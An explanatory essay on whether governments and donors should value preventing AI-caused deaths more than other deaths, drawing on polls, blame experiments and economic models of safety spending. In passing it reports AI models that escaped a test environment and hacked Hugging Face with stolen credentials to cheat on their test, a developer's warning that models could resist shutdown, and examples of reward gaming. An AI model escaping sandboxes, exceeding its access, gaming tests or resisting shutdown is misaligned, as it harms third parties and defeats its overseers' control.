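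The researchers then changed the scenario for other groups of Britons. When the victims were zebras, 44% thought the second step was worse. When the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody, 47% thought so. A similar change had a smaller, non-significant effect in the American sample. Reminding participants of the long-term consequences raised the share to 50%, and describing a very long and happy future raised it to 77%. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

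The experiments didn't vary the cause of the catastrophe, so they don't show whether people think extinction by AI is worse than extinction by an asteroid. They do suggest that people judge a global catastrophe largely as they judge a smaller one, by what happens to its victims. Coleman and colleagues found that people consider a painful extinction worse than a painless one. If blame or dread affects how people value preventing ordinary deaths, it could also affect how they value preventing extinction.

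### Whom do people blame when AI agents break into a company?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test (The Korea Times, *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models*, 2026).

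Experts disagreed about who was responsible. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that describing the AI as acting on its own shifted some of the blame away from OpenAI, even though people had decided to switch off its safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said that the AI "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both could be right, because an AI can act without instructions after someone carelessly makes that possible.

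The British public mostly blames the company. After reports of such break-ins, the polling firm YouGov asked who bears the most responsibility for them:

| Who is most responsible | Share of Britons |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems the AI entered | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

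These answers add up to 99%, so the AI itself was apparently not one of the options. The poll shows that Britons blame the developer more than they blame any other people, but not whether they blame the AI.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI contributed to unintended harm. Each juror judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Jurors could divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system. About 36% of them gave some of the fault to the AI.

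The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. (The range is so wide because there are several ways to calculate the shift.)

Suppose a juror blames the company for 40% of a $100,000 loss, the user for 20%, the victim for 10% and the AI for 30%. Under a rule that deducts only the victim's share of the fault, she recovers $90,000 if the AI's 30% is added to the company's share, but $60,000 if it is added to hers.

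This matters for the premium because people put less value on preventing deaths when they blame the victims. If they think somebody died because he trusted a chatbot's medical advice, they may want to spend less on preventing such deaths than on preventing deaths from floods. But the jurors' cases included reasons to blame the victims. In the fake kidnapping, for example, the criminals cloned a voice from videos the family had posted online, and the scam worked because the victim didn't check the story. People would have no similar reason to blame hospital patients who die because an AI agent has shut down the power grid.

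People can see an AI as a leading cause of harm and still hold its developer causally responsible, according to experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). Adding a developer to the story hardly changed judgments of the AI, but it reduced the responsibility people assigned to the human user. Apparently people divide blame among the humans involved and judge the AI separately.

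In one version of the story, the developer had ignored the results of safety evaluations for profit, and in another it had never done the evaluations. Participants judged the developer about the same in both, although the first sounds reckless and the second only negligent. The versions also differed in how independently the AI acted, so this isn't a clean test of whether people distinguish recklessness from negligence.

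Some critics worry that calling AI "rogue" will still protect companies. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that such words could thwart the official investigations into the Hugging Face break-in by distracting from the company's decisions. The YouGov poll doesn't settle this, since respondents couldn't choose the AI as an answer. The experiments on causality are mildly reassuring, at least about ordinary people's judgments.

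If people blame companies for AI accidents, the best comparisons are rail crashes and chemical leaks, not terrorism. The British studies of those hazards give little reason to expect that people would then pay much more to prevent AI deaths than other deaths.

### Do people judge machines more harshly than humans?

Self-driving cars should provide a good test, because a machine and a person can cause the same crash. The evidence is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study by Awad and colleagues in which a human and an automated system shared the driving. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. But Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested.

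The difference may depend on whether the human and the machine share the driving. When both are at fault in the same crash, people can blame the human, whom they may expect to correct the machine. When each drives alone, people may expect more of the machine because it can't get tired or drunk.

Experiments on other kinds of harm are no more consistent. In one reviewed by Nguyen and colleagues, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a similar degree. In another, based on publicised AI failures, people thought the AI had acted more wrongly when it committed a moral violation, but this didn't change how they judged the organisation, the programmers or the users. Bigman and colleagues found in 2022 that discrimination by an algorithm aroused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. But people might be angry with a manager because they suspect him of prejudice, and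 not suspect an algorithm of it. A crash doesn't raise that suspicion, so the result may not apply to deaths.

If the outrage effect depends on anger at a wrongdoer, less outrage at algorithms would mean that people pay a smaller premium to prevent deaths caused by AI. But people may judge blame and payment separately. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Somebody could feel little anger at a self-driving car and still want its manufacturer to spend heavily on making it safer. None of these studies measured how much people would pay to prevent a crash.

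### Are people more afraid of AI or of people who use it?

Americans worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing harm. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% said the first concerned them more, and 33% said the second. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a sample of 1,202 adults and a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

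This result could reflect a preference for stopping malicious people or a belief that misuse is more likely. Criminals already use AI for scams, while an autonomous attack on humanity is still hypothetical. The question also compared concern about the two dangers without fixing the number of deaths or the odds.

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question before a talk about the risk. The audience had chosen to attend, so they don't represent the public. Someone who believes the risk is 50% should pay about ten times as much to halve it as someone who believes it is 5%,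 even if both value all deaths equally.

An American survey that GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published in 2019 put AI in the same list as natural hazards and terrorism. People rated how likely each was and how large its impact would be:

| Risk | Average perceived likelihood | Average perceived impact |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
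| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |

Of the 15 risks in the survey, respondents rated only climate change lower than AI for impact. They evidently didn't think AI was a more serious danger just because humans would be responsible for it. Public opinion of AI has probably changed since then. In October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

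Americans have also become angrier about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share who described themselves as angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger is the emotion behind the outrage effect, so this might raise what people would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe. But they may be angry about jobs or data centres, which that spending wouldn't address.

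### Does support for regulation reveal what people would pay?

Most Americans and Britons support rules for AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In Britain, YouGov found that 64% supported making companies legally liable for the damage their AI causes and 61% supported stricter regulation of testing. Only 24% favoured letting the industry regulate itself.

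These answers are more informative than a poll about worry, because slower development has drawbacks. One is losing ground to other countries, and 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal notes that the poll doesn't show how they would rank that against safety. When another poll made 1,277 Americans choose, 73% said that developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

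But people give up something by supporting a slowdown only if they want what AI would bring. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Slower development might benefit them even without a risk of catastrophe. Companies also bear the costs of regulation, and 74% of respondents had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. A better measure of willingness to pay would be how much tax people would accept, or which treatments and services they want but would wait longer to get.

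### How could an experiment isolate the effect of AI?

Researchers would have to keep the deaths and the remedy the same and change only the cause. Suppose a power failure is expected to kill 100 hospital patients in the next ten years unless the government buys backup generators, which would save them all. Each respondent reads one of these explanations for the failure and states the most extra tax they would pay for the generators:

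- A solar storm damages the grid.
- Hackers shut down the grid without using AI.
- Hackers shut down the grid with the help of AI.
- A company negligently releases ordinary software that shuts down the grid.
- A company negligently lets an AI agent escape from a test, and the agent shuts down the grid.

The two stories about hackers would show whether the involvement of AI changes how much people pay to prevent intentional harm, and the two about companies would show the same for unintentional harm. If people paid the same to prevent deaths from the escaped agent as from the faulty software, and less for the solar storm, they would be treating deaths from AI as ordinary industrial accidents. If they paid the same for the agent as for the storm, but more for the software, they would be treating AI more like a natural hazard. If they paid a different amount for the agent than for either of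 the others, that would suggest they see AI as a separate kind of cause.

Researchers would need a large sample to detect a small premium. If the logarithms of people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 2 at the 5% significance level would require about 33 people per story. A premium of 1.2 would require about 470 per story, or roughly 2,400 for all five stories.

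Many people offer the same amount of money for any good cause, so another group should choose between saving different numbers of patients in two cities, one facing the solar storm and the other the escaped agent. To adapt the design to extinction, researchers could compare an asteroid with an AI attack and offer a shelter against each, but people may not believe a shelter would protect anyone from AI.

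Researchers should also ask what else respondents imagined. Someone who pictures the AI agent escaping from the power grid's computers and attacking other countries would be paying to prevent far more than 100 deaths.

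## Should the premium apply to AI catastrophe risk?

If wrongdoing makes a death more important to prevent, a premium should apply to some AI catastrophes and not to others, because people could be much more to blame for some than for others. But a premium would rarely change what a government ought to spend. Calculations without one already support spending large sums, and estimates of what the money would achieve differ by much more than a factor of two.

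### Who would be to blame?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, distinguishes two dangers. Malicious people might use AI to invent a virus much deadlier than smallpox, or a superintelligent AI might be beyond human control. Gilson (2026), who wrote about Jones's work for Stanford's business school, adds that such an AI might wipe out humanity without malice. The AI would then be no more to blame than Wolff's killer sharks. Any blame would fall on the people who built or released it, and how much would depend on what they knew.

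If a cult used an AI system to design a virus and released it, that would be mass murder, so the argument that victims suffer a wrong as well as a death would apply in full. The developer might share the blame if it had made misuse easy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly named biological weapons as a possible misuse of AI and says it has strict guardrails against it. A competitor that took no such precautions could not plausibly claim that it was unaware of the danger.

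Suppose a company releases an AI system even though its own staff think there is a 5% chance of losing control of it, and the system kills millions. Nobody wanted those deaths, but the company was reckless if it did not properly weigh the risk. If the premium depends only on culpability, it should be smaller for the company than for the cult. But a government that knew of the danger and allowed the release helped create the risk, like the ministry that ignored the cracks above its quarry. That government may therefore owe people more protection from the company than from the cult.

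Blame is harder to assign in a race. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, warn that competing companies and countries may cut corners, and that those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. For example, suppose five companies could each release a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each would do so only if it thought the risk was below 5%. If they estimate the risk at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, their average estimate is exactly right and four of them hold back, but the company that estimated 2% releases the system, sincerely believing that it is being careful.

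Companies in a race can also say that stopping would achieve nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as a statement that it will not slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. If every company can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, each is less responsible for the outcome. The victims are still wronged, because the companies and governments together could have agreed to stop. But people may be less angry, just as the Dutch offered less to protect seals from climate change than from drilling.

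The last possibility is that a careful developer tests its system thoroughly and the system still fails in a way no expert had imagined. Those deaths would be a blameless accident, so, as with a landslide, there would be no wrongdoing to justify a premium.

However, few failures are likely to qualify. Shulman and Thornley describe an AI system that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that used camera angles to make a robot hand appear to be doing its task. A third learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the course, but still headed right when researchers moved the coin. Developers may not foresee the exact failure, but they know that their systems can develop goals nobody intended.

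### Did the developers know?

Jones wrote in March 2025 that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had all warned that AI could be catastrophic without enough care. In October 2026, Anthropic included a similar warning in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its models could "resist shutdown", and that later models could inherit flaws from them that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* also reports a warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures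 in place.

After statements like these, a developer could not claim that such a catastrophe was unforeseeable. But foreseeing a risk is different from being reckless about it. Carmakers know that some of their customers will die in crashes, but few people think they should stop making cars.

Anthropic can also reply that it acts lawfully, takes precautions and expects great benefits, such as cures for diseases. Its warning applied to AI that developers build and operate without enough safeguards. The founders told investors they had started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

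The appeal to the law is weak, since a quarry's operator can obey every regulation and still know that the slope is about to fall. The appeal to benefits is much better. Jones reports finding in an earlier paper (2024) that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Suppose a new AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but would otherwise cut each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.5% a year for ten years. About 5% of people would avoid dying in that time, so releasing the system would, on average, save more people now alive than it would kill.

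Even then, the company would be reckless if it could have provided most of the benefits more slowly and at much lower risk. Motorists also accept some danger in return for getting around, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used AI or agreed to the risk.

The S-1 is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, because companies must disclose possible risks to investors. CBS News quotes an expert on stock market listings who says that long lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays the danger. Some staff have spoken more bluntly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", and that one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. These public statements are good evidence of foresight,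 but whether any developer is reckless also depends on its precautions and the alternatives it turned down.

### What if nobody survives?

Some of the best reasons for spending more to prevent terrorism don't apply to the worst AI catastrophes. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to feel afraid or lose business, so the only fear to count would be what people felt beforehand.

Deterrence is also weaker when the risk is human extinction. No courts would remain to hear a lawsuit, so the fear of being sued gives a company no reason to prevent extinction. A cult that wants everyone dead, including its own members, will not worry about prison. Governments can still punish failed plots and unsafe tests, and these penalties may deter others.

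The table shows which reasons survive in each case.

| Kind of AI catastrophe | Reasons for a premium if some people survive | Reasons if nobody survives |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Wrong to the victims, deterrence of other attackers, indirect harm | Wrong to the victims |
| Release despite a known danger | Wrong to the victims if the release was reckless, the government's responsibility, deterrence of other developers, indirect harm | Wrong to the victims if the release was reckless, the government's responsibility |
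| Competitive race | The same, but with blame spread widely and deterrence only from rules that bind every competitor | The same as for release despite a known danger, but with blame spread widely |
| Unforeseeable failure | Indirect harm, as in a natural disaster | None |

Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which could justify spending more to prevent an event that kills everyone than one that kills half of humanity. But this reason applies equally to extinction by AI and by asteroid, so it doesn't justify spending more to prevent one than the other.

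### How much is worth spending without a premium?

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if it ignores future generations. They consider AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that would kill at least 5 billion people. Based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85% per decade. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

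They then list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume these would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would prevent 181,500 American deaths on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the government pays at once and the benefit comes ten years later, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

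These assumptions are all deliberately cautious, except perhaps the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

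Their calculation is limited evidence about AI spending because they estimate a single reduction in risk for the whole package. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion might go on AI safety and governance. The AI spending could be much better or much worse value than the rest.

Jones considers only AI, starting from a comparison with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

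That sum is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, but spending may remove only some of it. In Jones's model, people choose how much of their income to spend on safety for a period, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If they spend x, the risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. Because of the exponential term, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the last. In his main estimate, Jones assumes a 1% risk at the end of ten years, half of it removable. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. People should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more to them than a dollar of ordinary consumption.

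| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| $5 million per life instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| $15 million per life | 20.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

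Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. But in 33.1% of them it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

For the United States, 15.8% of GDP is about $4.6 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI over a decade is $1 billion a year. Theirs is the cost of some measures that governments could start now, while Jones's is the best budget if spending kept improving safety at the rate he assumes, which nobody has measured. His model gives good reason to think that the present value of safety could be enormous, but not that anyone knows how to spend trillions of dollars on it usefully.

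Neither calculation includes a premium for human causation. Shulman and Thornley do suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic because those deaths would be especially unpleasant, but that reason would also apply to a natural plague with the same symptoms.

### Why not multiply the value of a life by the whole population?

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) explains that the value of a statistical life holds only for tiny changes in risk. A value of $13 million per statistical life therefore doesn't imply that saving all 340 million Americans is worth $4,420 trillion.

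Someone who pays $1,300 to cut her risk of death by 1 in 10,000 is still almost as rich as before. If she kept buying safety at that price, she would eventually have to give up her house and then food. Each dollar would matter more to her as she had less money left, so she would offer less for each further reduction of 1 in 10,000. Avoiding certain death at the original rate would cost $13 million, which she could not pay if she had only $2 million. Martin and Pindyck cite an estimate by Hugonnier and colleagues in which the value of a statistical life was about $8.4 million, but people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

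The "dead anyway" effect, as economists call it, works in the opposite direction. People who are likely to die soon have little reason to save their money, so they may pay more for each small improvement in their chances of survival, though their total spending is still limited by the money they have.

A country's wealth limits what it can pay to prevent a catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck calculate that applying a typical value of a statistical life to every American gives a total of about $3,000 trillion. The country's total output over the next 40 years is worth about $800 trillion today. Americans could not pay $3,000 trillion to survive, let alone double that because the threat was human-caused.

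Adding up what people would pay to avoid each catastrophe separately is also misleading. In one version of Martin and Pindyck's model, people would give up about 10% of their consumption to eliminate pandemics and 23% to eliminate severe economic contractions, but less than 31% to eliminate both. Each threat makes people more anxious to avoid the other, so they would pay less to remove one if the other were already gone. Adding separate values for protection from AI, pandemics and nuclear war could therefore overstate what people would pay for all three.

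The usual value is safer to use for small reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley note that researchers often ask about a reduction of 1 in 10,000. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is ten times as large. At $13 million per life, it would cost each person $13,000, or $1,300 a year for ten years. This goes beyond the method's usual range, but the result is not absurd. A reduction of a full percentage point would cost each person $130,000, about one and a half times annual GDP per person, and the method is not reliable for a reduction that large.

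### When would a premium change the decision?

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and a programme would cut the risk of it by 0.1 percentage points. The programme would prevent 340,000 deaths on average. If preventing each death is valued at $13 million, slightly less than the US Department of Transportation's 2024 figure of $13.7 million, the benefit is $4.4 trillion. A premium of 2 would double that to $8.8 trillion.

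The premium affects whether the government should fund the programme only if the programme costs between $4.4 trillion and $8.8 trillion. With or without the premium, the government should fund it below that range and reject it above.

Most proposals are much cheaper than that, so it is more useful to ask how effective a programme must be to break even. One that costs $400 billion must cut the risk by about 1 in 11,000, or by 1 in 22,000 with a premium of 2. An analyst would have to be sure that the true reduction lies between those two figures to know that the premium makes a difference.

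Nobody can estimate the effect of AI safety spending that precisely. Jones uses an AI risk of 1% over about a decade, Ord estimates 10% over a century, and the Anthropic researcher whom Semafor mentions put it above 10%. They also disagree about how much spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley give two estimates for their own package that differ by a factor of five.

Suppose an analyst thinks that the $400 billion programme might cut the risk by anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and that each factor of ten within that range is equally likely. The chance that the true figure falls where a premium of 2 would change the decision is only about 10% (log 2 divided by log 1,000). But she should act on the average of the possibilities, about 1 in 700, which comfortably justifies the programme without a premium.

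When the budget is already large, a premium also raises it less than proportionally. Jones's model multiplies the risk by the value of a life, so a premium of 2 has the same effect as doubling the risk. It would raise his main estimate from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%, an increase of less than half, because people who already spend so much on safety find it harder to give up more.

In a few cases, the premium does determine whether any spending is justified. Jones's rule of thumb is that spending is worthwhile if its effectiveness multiplied by people's willingness to pay is more than 1. On his main assumptions, the product is 3. If spending can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the product falls to 0.6 and the best budget is zero, but a premium of 2 would raise it to 1.2 and justify some spending. If instead the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, the product is 0.3, and a premium of 2 would raise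 it only to 0.6, which is still too low.

Shulman and Thornley give a similar example, of a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the benefit to Americans is $646 billion, so the United States should not pay for it alone. A premium of 2 would reverse that decision. But they point out that other countries could share the cost, since the programme would protect their citizens too. Including the benefit to those citizens is a much less controversial way to justify the programme than doubling the benefit to Americans.

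### AI safety or a health charity?

A donor with $10 million faces a similar choice. Suppose a health charity could save 2,000 people from a natural disease, at $5,000 each, and an AI safety group could slightly reduce the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. The table shows what the donor should do if she wants to save the most lives, and if she gives deaths from AI double weight.

| Cut in the risk from the AI grant | Lives saved on average | Choice without a premium | Choice with a premium of 2 |
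|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 million | 500 | Health charity | Health charity |
| 1 in 5 million | 1,600 | Health charity | AI safety |
| 1 in 2 million | 4,000 | AI safety | AI safety |

The premium reverses the ranking only if the health charity saves more lives per dollar than the AI group, but fewer than twice as many. In this example, that happens only if the AI grant cuts the risk by between 1 in 8 million and 1 in 4 million. The donor can check the charity's results by counting how many patients survive, but nobody can observe a 1-in-4-million change in the risk of human extinction. She would do better to look for evidence about which AI safety work is effective than to decide how much worse a human-caused death is.

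She should also be consistent about blame. If the charity's patients are dying because officials stole the money for their clinic, those deaths are human-caused too, and a premium for wrongdoing should apply to both options.

### Should deaths from AI count for more?

The most persuasive argument for a premium is about responsibility. Governments allow companies to build AI systems that the companies themselves describe as potentially catastrophic, and they tax the profits, so they contribute to this risk in a way that they don't contribute to the risk from asteroids. Most of the people at risk have no say in what the companies release. If wrongs matter in themselves, and if people who help to create a danger owe more to those they endanger, a government should do more to protect its citizens from reckless AI development than from an equally deadly natural hazard.

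This is a strong reason for governments to regulate AI, but a less persuasive one for letting more people die of other causes. Suppose $1 billion could cut the risk of human extinction from AI by 1 in a million, or the risk from a natural pandemic by 1.5 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the AI programme would save 8,000 lives on average and the pandemic programme 12,000. A premium of 2 would make the AI programme look better, even though it would save 4,000 fewer lives on average.

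A premium based on culpability would also have a perverse result. Suppose two companies are equally dangerous, but one studies the risks of its AI and publishes them, while the other is honestly unaware of them. The first is arguably more culpable if it releases its system, because it knew what might happen. A government that followed the premium would then pay more to save people from the company that had warned them. Treating ignorance as negligence when a company should have known better would reduce this difference, but might not remove it.

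As with badly built levees, officials would also have to guess in advance whether anyone would be to blame for a disaster. The same research on controlling AI systems might prevent one caused by a reckless company, a race between developers or an unforeseeable failure.

The case against a premium is stronger, at least for deciding how much to spend.

### Who should pay?

A government can value all deaths equally and still make AI companies pay to prevent the ones they might cause. Jones argues that AI companies' actions have huge effects on people outside the companies, and asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research.

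Making companies pay compensation after a disaster would not be enough. CBS News reports that Anthropic's expected market value is over $1 trillion. A disaster that killed 340,000 Americans would do $4.4 trillion of harm in deaths alone, so the company could not pay even if it sold everything it owned. Anthropic has also told investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that can lose only about $1 trillion has too little reason to prevent a loss of $4.4 trillion, and compensation would be impossible if everyone died.

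Governments could instead charge for the risk in advance. If releasing a system adds a 1 in a million chance of killing all 340 million Americans, it causes 340 deaths on average. At $13 million per death, the developer should pay about $4.4 billion before the release, or show that it has made the system safer. The risk would be difficult to estimate, and companies would dispute the estimate. But even a rough charge would give them a reason to reduce the danger, and if it applied to every company, none would fall behind its rivals by paying.

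Even a careful developer might have to pay for the ordinary risk of its product, because it profits from the product and the people it endangers do not. A reckless developer should arguably pay a penalty on top of that charge, and members of a cult that planned a massacre should go to prison. The government should fund any useful safety work that this money doesn't cover, since the public would otherwise be unprotected while companies argued over who should pay.
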